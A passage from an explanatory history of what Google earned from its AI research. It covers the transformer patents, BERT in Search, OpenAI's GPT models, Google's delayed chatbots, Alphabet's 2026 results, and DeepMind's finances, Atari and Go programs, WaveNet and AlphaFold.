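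Vijay Pande, who interviewed Uszkoreit for a16z, suggested that only a large company could have afforded the project. Uszkoreit replied that the size of the company was "not quite that crucial" and that a start-up could have done it. He thought it mattered more that the work was done in industry, where the incentives suit this sort of exploratory project better.

The researchers' problem came from Google's products, and Uszkoreit got his idea from search data that no university had. But the paper's experiments used only public text collections, which Facebook and the universities also used, so anyone could compare the results. Google Translate's main contribution at this stage was its 2016 system, which served as a strong baseline.

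Google let the eight publish the method and the code, though it also applied for patents. Uszkoreit attributes this openness to a sincere belief within the company that progress in the field would benefit everyone. He also gives a less flattering reason. In his view, the deep-learning groups were unusually separate from the product groups, so their results felt like research and Google did not protect them as it did its trade secrets.

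### Whether the organisation made the difference

Facebook's work makes it hard to credit Google's arrangements for the paper. Five Facebook researchers had also dropped recurrence, tested their network on the same sentences and published a month earlier. They evidently had computers, freedom and permission to publish too. University groups also had parts of the answer. "Attention Is All You Need" cites successful uses of self-attention in reading comprehension, summarising and representing sentences, including work from Edinburgh and Montreal, but nearly all of that work still used a recurrent network.

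Google had an unusual number of people working on the same problem in different ways. Uszkoreit had dropped recurrence for comparing sentences, Kaiser had built parallel networks, and Shazeer had pushed the recurrent translator further than anyone else. Nal Kalchbrenner and colleagues at DeepMind, which Google owned, had made a translation network without recurrence called ByteNet, which scored 23.8 on German. Uszkoreit, Kaiser and Shazeer went on to co-write the transformer paper, which thanked Kalchbrenner for comments and inspiration. This evidence comes from papers of the time rather than later recollections.

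A university could have bought the machine, but would have found it much harder to get eight people with these skills to work on one paper and share the credit equally, since a doctoral student needs a paper of their own. Facebook could have invented the transformer, and might have within a year or two. So the organisation probably affected when the transformer appeared and how well it worked at first, more than whether anyone would invent it.

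Everyone who describes the conditions at Google is looking back on a success, most of them years later and several while running their own companies. Nobody interviews the people whose hallway conversations led nowhere, and Google must have had many of those. Freedom alone can't explain the result either, because many of the researchers Jones remembers tinkering with recurrent networks for small gains were presumably free to work on something else.

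Polosukhin's part is harder to turn into a management lesson. He was willing to take risks because he had resigned. A company that made managers leave as soon as they resigned would have lost him when he was most useful, but no company could plan a research programme around people's notice periods.

Separating research from products had a drawback. Uszkoreit told a16z that Google's research was driven by products when he arrived. Once neural networks came back, he said, nobody could see a direct path from them to a service, and the work became more academic, "driven by leaps rather than steps". Under the hybrid method of 2012, by contrast, the people who had an idea also wrote the production code. The eight researchers had room for a leap, but no product group was waiting for their result as Google Translate had waited for Le's. Uszkoreit thinks a company in that position will probably underuse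 a technology just as it becomes important. He adds in Google's defence that OpenAI also took years to make a product from the transformer, and kept publishing much of its work until ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI too.

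## What Google and others earned from the transformer

Google began using the transformer in Search, its most profitable product, a little over two years after the 2017 paper. It did so through BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), a network that Google researchers published in October 2018 and that uses only the encoder half of the transformer.

A decoder learns by predicting each word from the words before it. BERT's training program hides about 15 per cent of the words in a text and adjusts the network until it can fill them in. In "I arrived at the ___ after crossing the river", a decoder can use only "I arrived at the", so "airport" would be a reasonable guess. BERT can also use "after crossing the river", which makes "airport" less likely. Once the network has learned from a great deal of ordinary text in this way, it needs fairly few labelled examples to learn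 a particular job, such as judging whether a web page answers a question.

Google announced in October 2019 that it was using BERT to rank search results. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* gives the example "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The older system overlooked the word "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. Google expected BERT to help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States, and also used it to pick the short answers at the top of the page in about two dozen countries. Some BERT models were too demanding for ordinary processors, so Google served search results from its latest Cloud TPUs for the first time. BERT still made mistakes, such as giving a community called "South Nebraska" as its best guess for what state is south of Nebraska.

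By October 2020 Google used BERT on almost every English query, according to Search Engine Land's *Google* (2020). BERT can process a query without changing its results, so that figure measures only how widely Google used it. Google's *How AI powers great search results* describes BERT as one of hundreds of algorithms and models that work together. Google has never published what BERT added to its revenue.

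Google also released BERT for free, and Microsoft soon used the same methods. In November 2019, Microsoft reported that Bing had been running large transformer models since April, six months before Google's announcement. This head start made little difference to the market because Google had nearly all the users, so in Search, at least, the company with the complementary assets kept most of the benefit.

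### The patent

Google filed its first, provisional patent application on the transformer on 23 May 2017, twenty days before the paper went online. The US patent office issued patent 10,452,978 on 22 October 2019, according to the patent listings on Trea.

A patent's claims define what its owner can stop others from doing, and a product infringes a claim only if it has every element in it. In *What Founders Must Know*, a guide for start-ups, the patent attorney Rapacke explains that Google's transformer patent requires both an encoder and a decoder, so a product does not infringe simply by using attention. GPT models have no encoder. In the forum discussion *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly*, one participant suggests this as a reason several companies can sell language models at once.

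The suggestion is right about the first patent but leaves out the later ones. In July 2020 the patent office granted Google a second patent on the same invention, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020). Its first claim covers a decoder that computes queries, keys and values from the words it has already produced. Only a later, narrower claim adds attention to an encoder's output. But the first claim also describes a decoder that receives a representation of every item in the input, and lawyers could dispute whether a GPT model reading a prompt fits that description.

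Google then applied for a patent on networks with no encoder, *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Goodrich and colleagues, 2020). It now holds that patent too, and according to Rapacke it was still filing applications related to the original one in December 2024. An American patent normally lasts 20 years from the first full application, which Google made in 2018, so the original patents should run until about 2038.

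Google appears not to have sued anyone over its transformer patents. *Google LLC*, a page in Stanford Law School's database of patent suits, lists 81 cases in which Google is accused of infringing and one in which it accuses another company, the loudspeaker maker Sonos. Licensing is harder to rule out. Large technology companies often swap rights to whole portfolios without publishing the terms. In 2014 Google and Samsung agreed to share their existing patents and any they filed over the next ten years, which would include those filed in 2017. There is no public report of a company paying Google for the transformer alone.

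Google has several reasons not to enforce the patents. American courts have been hard on this kind of claim. *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by the lawyer Alexis Cohen, counts only 53 suits in 2025 over patents in the class that covers neural networks, although the patent office granted more than 32,000 such patents that year. Most of the suits that have been resolved ended in a settlement, a withdrawal or a finding that the patent was invalid. Google also says in *Reforming the patent system to support American innovation* that it was among the first companies to promise not to sue users of open-source software over specified patents unless they attacked first.

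Google would also risk retaliation if it sued, though not from OpenAI itself. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) found that OpenAI owns 69 patent families, none on how to build a model. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, has 865 families on generative AI alone, against Alphabet's 1,083, by Rapacke's figures. Cohen notes that smartphone suits multiplied only several years after the phones went on sale, so Google could still decide to sue.

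### How OpenAI used the design

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, published its first GPT model in June 2018, a year after the transformer paper. Ilya Sutskever, one of the GPT paper's four authors, had left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI.

OpenAI's model was a 12-layer decoder with about 117 million parameters. It learned to predict the next word by training on some 7,000 unpublished books, and OpenAI then trained it a little more for each task, such as answering questions. The first stage took a month on eight graphics processors, the same number that Vaswani and colleagues had used, and a small laboratory could easily afford that.

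Seven Google researchers, including Shazeer and Kaiser, removed the encoder before OpenAI did. They had done it by January 2018 for a network that wrote Wikipedia-style articles from long source documents, and OpenAI's paper cited their paper. The same seven are the inventors on Google's decoder-only patent.

OpenAI's own contribution was to build much larger models before anyone could be sure they would be worth the money. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 1,500 times as many as the first GPT model. OpenAI could not have paid for that alone, so in 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft, which also supplied the data centres. Google had far more computing power than OpenAI, but OpenAI only needed a partner with plenty of computing power and a reason to want a share of the result.

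Later OpenAI models also learned from people's ratings of their answers, which made them much better at following instructions. A fair share of ChatGPT's value comes from this work and from the scaling, and PatentVest points out that OpenAI published both without patenting them. Google was therefore free to use OpenAI's methods, just as OpenAI had used Google's.

### Why Google kept its chatbots back

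Google had a good chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. Meena, which it described in January 2020, was a transformer with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on public social media conversations. Google asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, since "I don't know" makes sense almost anywhere. Meena averaged 79 per cent on the two tests, compared with 86 per cent for humans and 56 per cent for the best older chatbot. Google decided against a public demonstration, citing concerns about safety and bias.

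Its successor, LaMDA, appeared in 2021 and grew to 137 billion parameters. Google trained it further on examples that people had labelled as safe or unsafe, and taught it to look up facts. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had been testing it, said publicly that he thought LaMDA was sentient, and Google dismissed him the next month. In August Google let a limited number of people try a restricted version through an app.

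The safety worry was reasonable. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot, Tay, on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Google was also concerned about its reputation. In December 2022, CNBC reported, Jeff Dean told a staff meeting that Google had to move more cautiously than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose by giving people wrong answers.

Outsiders have suggested a third reason, which Google has not given: a chatbot would hurt its advertising. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told the New York Times that people who get a perfect answer have no reason to click on an advertisement. This closely resembles Arrow's argument about monopolists. An exchange with a large model also cost more than an ordinary search, probably ten times as much, Alphabet's chairman John Hennessy told Reuters in February 2023.

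Google put BERT into Search within a year but held back a chatbot. Concern for revenue would explain both decisions, because BERT improved the page of results without moving the advertisements, while a chatbot would have replaced the page. Concern for safety would explain them equally well, because BERT only ranks pages that other people have written, while a chatbot can write something offensive of its own. Both motives probably mattered, but it's unclear from these decisions which mattered more.

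### ChatGPT and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free trial, and a million people signed up in five days. Google had had a similar scare about ten years earlier, when Apple announced its voice assistant Siri and Google's managers feared that direct spoken answers would take away search traffic. Uszkoreit, whose group got much more attention as a result, later called that "a false panic". Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was moving teams onto AI products.

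On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. It had taken less than ten weeks, which suggests that the technology had been more or less ready and that Google had not yet decided to launch it. But in Google's own advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed this out two days later, and Alphabet's shares fell by about 8 per cent that day, a loss of roughly $100 billion in market value.

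The telescope error doesn't explain the whole fall in the share price. Microsoft had shown a version of Bing that used an OpenAI model the day before, and investors were pricing in the possibility that Google would lose its hold on search. So far it hasn't. Search revenue rose from $42.6 billion in the last quarter of 2022 to $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, merged Google Brain with DeepMind the following month, and renamed the chatbot Gemini in February 2024.

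### Where the eight authors went

By the end of 2023 all eight authors of the 2017 paper had left Google. Seven of them helped to found companies.

| Person | Went to | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | NEAR (2017) | Began with AI that writes programs, then built a blockchain |
| Aidan Gomez | Cohere (2019) | Language models for companies |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Inceptive (2021) | Medicines made of RNA |
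| Noam Shazeer | Character.AI (2021) | Chatbots that play characters |
| Łukasz Kaiser | OpenAI (2021) | Joined as a researcher |
| Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar | Adept (2022), then Essential AI (2023) | AI that carries out office tasks |
| Llion Jones | Sakana AI (2023) | A research company in Tokyo |

None of these start-ups has come close to OpenAI in size. Inventing the transformer evidently gave little commercial advantage once everyone could read how it worked, and money and computing power were scarcer than that knowledge.

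Shazeer's is the only departure that can be given a price. He had built Meena with his colleague Daniel De Freitas, pressed Google to release it, and left in 2021 to start Character.AI with De Freitas. He has said that large companies don't launch anything fun because they see too much risk to their brands. Later events at Character.AI gave some support to Google's caution. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that a chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

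In August 2024 Google brought Shazeer back through a licensing agreement with Character.AI. The Wall Street Journal put the cost at about $2.7 billion. The money also bought out Character.AI's investors and brought De Freitas and other staff to Google, but the Journal's reporting left little doubt that Google wanted Shazeer most. He became a technical leader of Gemini alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. In June 2026 he left for OpenAI (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since the company began.

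Shazeer left Google after 21 years. Google later paid a very large sum to bring him back, and he stayed for less than two years.

### Google's results in 2026

Alphabet's results for July to September 2026 show where AI now earns money and what it costs. The figures below are in billions of dollars and come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Those marked "about" are calculated from the growth rates.

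| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 102.3 | 127.6 |
| Search revenue | about 57 | 63.4 |
| Google Cloud revenue | about 15 | 30.7 |
| Operating income | about 31 | 40.6 |
| Google Cloud's operating income | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| Net income | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| Capital spending | 24 | 51.4 |

Net income fell because of an $8.7 billion paper loss on Alphabet's investments in other companies, which one analyst quoted by Gerut attributed to its stake in SpaceX. The loss is a poor guide to what Alphabet earns from AI. The operating figures are more useful, and they can be compared with each way an invention might make money for its owner.

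There is no sign that Google has earned any **licence income** from the transformer. Even a successful licensing campaign would not have brought in much by Google's standards. If rivals' products earned $100 billion a year and Google collected a 1 per cent royalty, it would receive $1 billion a year, a little over two days of Alphabet's operating income at the latest quarter's rate.

**Better existing products** are almost certainly worth much more, but nobody outside Google can say how much. *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution* notes that Search and Translate now use the transformer. Estimating what it adds would require knowing what Search would have earned without it and what a competitor's search engine would have looked like by now. Each extra 1 per cent of Search revenue is now worth about $2.5 billion a year, nearly the reported price of the Character.AI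 deal. If BERT and its successors have raised Search revenue by even 1 per cent, they have paid for the 2017 research many times over.

It is less clear whether AI raises Search revenue now that it writes answers as well as ranking pages. Pichai said in October that AI was helping queries grow at their fastest rate in five years, yet Search revenue grew by 12 per cent in the third quarter, down from 17 per cent in the second and 19 in the first. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on advertisements rose by 8 per cent and the price of each click by 4 per cent, which together account for the 12 per cent. Clicks had risen by 11 per cent over the first nine months. One would expect clicks to grow more slowly while queries increased if people were getting their answers and moving on, as Awadallah predicted. But this is one quarter, and Search revenue is still growing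 by 12 per cent a year.

**New products** show up mainly in Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to other companies. Its revenue doubled in a year, and its quarterly operating income rose by $7.5 billion, about four-fifths of the growth in Alphabet's total. Cloud was 12 per cent of Alphabet's revenue in 2024 and is now 24 per cent. Most of that growth comes from demand for AI, nearly all of which runs on transformers. A plausible upper figure for Google's gain here since 2025 is therefore about $30 billion a year in extra profit, though some of that must come from ordinary storage and computing.

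The Gemini app has passed 1 billion users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Outside developers send nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute through Google's models, up 40 per cent in three months. Alphabet does not publish the app's revenue, so its profit or loss is unknown. Google also sells its TPUs more widely, including to competitors, though it first built the chips to keep voice search affordable. The chips are moving out of Google's cloud and into customers' own buildings, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the October call with investors.

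Alphabet expects capital spending of $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. If the equipment lasts six years, the 2026 spending alone will add about $33 billion a year to costs, slightly more than the annual gain in Cloud's profit. That comparison somewhat overstates the cost to Cloud, because the equipment also serves Search and Gemini and some of the cost is already in the accounts. But free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus $9.1 billion in the quarter, and Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June. Rijo also found commitments of $1.08 trillion in Alphabet's latest filing, some stretching past 2031.

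For two decades Google could easily pay for research out of advertising revenue. The 2017 experiments would have fitted on one machine. Exploiting the transformer is so expensive that even Google has had to ask shareholders for money. The company lost more than $280 billion in market value within hours of publishing these results, nearly three times what it lost over Bard. Gerut quotes an investor, David Wagner, who thought Cloud had done its job and that "the problem is everything else".

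### What rivals gained

Other companies gained the largest of these sums, which is also the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's last funding round, in March 2026, valued it at about $852 billion, according to PatentVest. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). These valuations total about $2.6 trillion for two companies whose main products are transformers.

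Part of this $2.6 trillion is cash from investors, including about $122 billion in OpenAI's last round and $81 billion in Anthropic's flotation. Much of the rest reflects expected profits that neither company has yet earned. Both companies also did a lot of their own research, especially on training methods, so the total is not simply money that Google missed out on.

Without Google, someone else would probably have found a similar design within a year or two, so only the value of having it that much earlier can be credited to the 2017 paper. The same is true of Google's own gains. The case for keeping the transformer secret is also weaker, because secrecy would have given Google a short lead at best and might have driven away the researchers who wanted to publish.

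Nvidia also benefited from the transformer, because it sells the chips on which most transformers run. It did not have to invent the design or compete with the companies that use it. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told the transformer's inventors in 2024 that "everything that we're enjoying today can be traced back to that moment", according to the company.

Google has recovered some of the spillover by a similar route. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, so part of Claude's revenue goes to Google Cloud as rent for the chips. Google has also owned shares in Anthropic since 2023. At the price on the first day of trading, 1 per cent of the company was worth $17.5 billion, several times what Google reportedly paid to bring Shazeer back.

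## DeepMind, AlphaFold and the cost of a science laboratory

Google Brain's networks were soon running in phones, translation and search, but DeepMind stayed apart from most product work after Google bought it in 2014, and it kept its own purpose. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, had founded the London laboratory in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes how Hassabis hesitated on a San Francisco stage that August before naming his goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

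DeepMind had almost no revenue when Google bought it for £400 million. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, as summarised in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, presents the sale as a way to get an owner that could keep funding the laboratory. Hassabis also negotiated limits on Google's control. According to 9to5Google, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and an ethics board was to have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. AGI might be the most valuable thing DeepMind could ever make, but giving up control of it was a small concession at the time because nobody knew how to build it.

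### Learning Atari games from the score

DeepMind's best-known work before Google bought it was a program that learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a console from the late 1970s. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) described the program a few weeks before the sale. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward, without being told which action was right. Here the reward was the change in the game's score.

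The program, a deep Q-network or DQN, took in the last four pictures on the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey dots, so that it could detect which way things were moving. For each possible joystick move it produced one number, Q, an estimate of all the points that would follow if the program made that move now and played well afterwards. As *Back to Basics* (2018) explains, the program then simply chose the move with the highest Q. Training reduced this squared error:

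(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Here s is the current screen, a is the move, r is the number of points the move earned, and s′ is the next screen. The maximum is over the moves a′ available on that screen, and γ, which was 0.99, makes later points count slightly less than earlier ones.

In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Suppose the network gives "left" a value of 5, the program moves left, and the ball breaks a brick for 1 point. If the best move on the next screen has a value of 6, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94. Training then adjusts the parameters to move the value of "left" slightly from 5 toward 6.94. Most of that target is the network's own estimate, but the 1 point comes from the game, and over millions of corrections the value of points scored spreads back to the moves that led to them.

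Successive screens are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order tends to fit the last few seconds and forget the rest. DeepMind stored past moves and trained the network on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Other researchers had invented replay and Q-learning around 1990, but DeepMind got them to work with a large network and raw pictures.

The 2013 program played seven games, beating earlier methods on six and an expert player on three. A version published in *Nature* in 2015 played 49 games with the same design and settings, after training on each for about 38 days' worth of play. It beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of them and reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb ladders and jump over a skull before earning any points. A program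 making random moves almost never gets that far, so it has no points to learn from.

The method was general, but a network trained on one game could not play another well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games. There is also some doubt about how much the deep network mattered. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) describes a much simpler program that did about as well as DQN. It had no layers and used a list of features, such as which colours appear at what distance from one another and how they move between pictures. However, Liang and colleagues designed those features after studying what DQN's network was built to notice, whereas DQN had learned its own. DeepMind did not produce a program that beat the human benchmark on all 57 of the standard games, including Montezuma's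 Revenge, until 2020.

### AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997 by looking many moves ahead and scoring each position with a formula that people had written, but nobody could write a good formula for Go.

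DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, replaced the formula with neural networks. DeepMind trained the *policy network*, which suggested moves, on 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. It predicted the human's next move 57 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for the best earlier program. It then played against older versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves from the games it had won. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.

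The *value network* estimated who would win from a given position. When first trained on the human games, it memorised them, because the positions in one game are nearly alike and all share one result. DeepMind then had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The squared error on unfamiliar positions fell from 0.37 to 0.23.

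AlphaGo combined the two in a tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. At each position the search tries the move with the highest value of

Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the tries that began with this move, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. P is the probability the policy network gave it, N is the number of tries made from this position, and n is how many of them used this move. (AlphaGo also multiplied the second term by a constant, taken as 1 here.)

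Suppose the search has made 16 tries, 15 with move A and one with move B, and both average 0.1. The policy network gave A a probability of 0.5 and B only 0.1. Move A scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 4/16 = 0.225 and move B scores 0.1 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.3, so the search tries B next. If B keeps losing, its average falls and the search returns to A. At the end of each line of play, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end. When its time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

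| Date | Opponent | Score | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 | 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 | 48 TPUs |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | 3–0 | 4 TPUs |

In the second game of its famous match against Lee, AlphaGo played a move, the 37th, that a human would choose about once in 10,000 times, according to Blake Crosley's *Engineering Philosophy*, an essay on Hassabis. The figure came from the policy network, which had learned from human games, so the search had chosen a move that the network rated as very unlikely. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

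AlphaGo hardly fitted Google's 2012 aim of helping users within a few years, since nobody pays much for a Go program. Hassabis told Stanford GSB (2026) that games were "the perfect proving ground" for testing ideas about algorithms. That is a good reason for a scientist to work on games, but an owner has to trust that the ideas will transfer to other uses, and the transfer can be expensive. *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (Dickson's site TechTalks, 2021) gives the example of AlphaStar, a later DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which cost millions of dollars and had little practical use unless someone spent millions more to adapt it.

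### What the accounts show

DeepMind is the only one of Google's laboratories whose finances outsiders can follow year by year, because as a British company it has to file accounts. The table gives them in millions of pounds. The figures up to 2020 come from press reports of the filings by BNN Bloomberg, BusinessLIVE (*Google's DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount*, 2020), ITPro (*Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*) and TechTalks. The later ones come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) and its report of the same title for 2024.

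| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 174 |

DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion in the three years to 2019. Google lent it money to cover the losses, and in 2019 waived £1.1 billion of that debt, including interest. Most of the spending went on people. Staff and related costs were £468 million in 2019, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. With about 1,000 employees, that was nearly half a million pounds each. The best-known researchers could earn more than $1 million a year because Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft also wanted to hire them.

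Alphabet could easily absorb these losses, although they were large for a laboratory. DeepMind lost about $650 million in 2019, which reduced Alphabet's profit by about 2 per cent, to $34 billion. Arrow expected large companies to be able to carry risky research because the losses would be small relative to their size.

In 2020 DeepMind's revenue tripled and it reported its first profit, but its revenue consists of payments from other Alphabet companies for research and development. A source told CNBC, as quoted by ITPro, that the income depended on what Alphabet chose to pay and "can be entirely arbitrary". That is probably a little too strong, because tax authorities expect companies in one group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would. A common way to satisfy them is to charge the cost of the work plus a margin, and DeepMind's figures look very much as if it does this.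 Since 2020 its revenue has been between 6 and 19 per cent above its expenses every year. When expenses fell by £244 million in 2022, revenue fell by £284 million, and both fell again in 2024.

Under that arrangement, the profit reflects the margin, not the value of the research. DeepMind could have reported the same £61 million in 2022 whether it had given Google an invention worth £10 billion or all its projects had failed. Some of its expenses are also charges from other Alphabet companies, which formally employ its staff. The directors attributed the fall in costs in 2024 to lower charges from the rest of the group. They also wrote that bringing the DeepMind and Google Brain teams together in 2023 "had no impact on the operations of the company", which suggests that the legal company is very different from the laboratory.

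The losses before 2020 are more informative, though they would not include the full cost of any computing that Google supplied below its market price. They show that Alphabet spent well over a billion pounds on DeepMind, on top of the purchase price, before it began paying for the work in a way that produced a profit on paper.

### The attempt to leave

While Google was lending DeepMind hundreds of millions of pounds, DeepMind's founders were trying to make it independent. According to Mallaby, Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards this, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. DeepMind's managers also asked for a legal structure like a non-profit's. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), they thought no single company should control technology as powerful as the kind they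 hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, regarded AI as the key to the company's future, so he had little apparent reason to let DeepMind go.

The founders' concern about control was serious, but they did not have enough money to run DeepMind independently. Its expenses in 2019 were £717 million, a little over $900 million. At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would have lasted about 13 months, and an independent DeepMind would also have had to rent computers, quite possibly from Google. OpenAI, which had started as a non-profit for much the same reason, had already turned to Microsoft for money. Axios now considers the failure lucky, since DeepMind is the only leading laboratory that does not have to raise its own money.

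### Cooling and speech

Alphabet did get some practical work out of DeepMind. According to TechTalks, a separate division handled this work, so most of the researchers could stay with the science. City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses* mentions the project Google advertised most, which cut the electricity used by its data centres.

DeepMind trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors in a data centre to predict how changes to the pumps, chillers and cooling towers would affect energy use. In 2016 it reported that following the networks' recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. Google's data centres then used about 12 per cent more electricity than the computers in them, and the trial cut that overhead, which includes cooling, by 15 per cent, or about 1.6 per cent of total use. Google used roughly 6 terawatt-hours of electricity that year.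 At $50 to $100 per megawatt-hour, the same saving across the company would have been worth $5 million to $10 million a year. It would be worth more now that Google uses several times as much power, but it could never have paid for DeepMind.

Synthetic speech was probably worth more. Older systems stitched together fragments of recorded speech and sounded choppy. DeepMind's WaveNet (2016) generated the sound wave itself, 16,000 numbers for each second of audio, predicting each number from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts words. Listeners rating American English speech from 1 to 5 gave WaveNet 4.21, the best stitched system 3.86 and a human recording 4.55, so WaveNet closed about half the gap to human speech. The first version took far longer than a second to produce a second of speech. DeepMind made it about a thousand times faster, and in October 2017 Google began using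 it for the voice of Google Assistant. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* also lists features for Android phones. As with speech recognition at Brain, Google already had the phones and needed only the better method.

DeepMind's venture into hospitals went less well. Its app, Streams, warned doctors when a patient's kidneys might be failing. In 2017 Britain's data regulator ruled that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. Google later took over the team. DeepMind lacked two complementary assets, patients' trust and a lawful right to their data.

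### The shape of a protein

After the match with Lee Sedol, DeepMind began work on predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem that biologists had been trying to solve for half a century. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, and most chains fold into a particular shape within moments of being made. The shape largely determines what the protein does, such as carrying oxygen or cutting up other proteins. Biologists could read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but to find the shape they had to grow crystals of the protein and fire x-rays at them, or use special electron microscopes, which could take years. By 2020 they knew about 180 million sequences but only about 170,000 structures.

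Every two years since 1994, research groups have tested their methods for predicting protein structures in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers hand out sequences whose structures laboratories have just worked out but not published, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of amino acids that the prediction puts within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If the four percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85. Biologists informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

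DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the contest in 2018, but its median score on the hardest proteins was just under 60. The team then rebuilt the system and entered it as AlphaFold 2 in the fourteenth contest, CASP14, in 2020. Its median score was 92.4 across all the proteins and 87 on the hardest. Half its predictions placed the backbone within about 1 ångström of its true position. The next best group's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

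### How AlphaFold 2 works

Much of the information comes from evolution. Versions of the same protein occur in many species, with small differences in sequence. Suppose the amino acid at position 12 has a positive charge and touches one at position 80 with a negative charge. A mutation that makes position 12 negative would push the two apart, and the animal might not survive unless position 80 also changed. If position 80 is positive in every species where position 12 is negative, and negative where position 12 is positive, the two probably touch, even though 67 amino acids lie between them.

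AlphaFold 2 starts by searching public databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with one row for each version of the protein and one column for each position. A second table has an entry for every pair of positions and comes to hold information about how far apart they are. A network of 48 blocks then refines both tables together, using each to help update the other. Like the transformer, the network uses attention, which it applies along the rows of the first table to relate different parts of a chain and down the columns to compare species.

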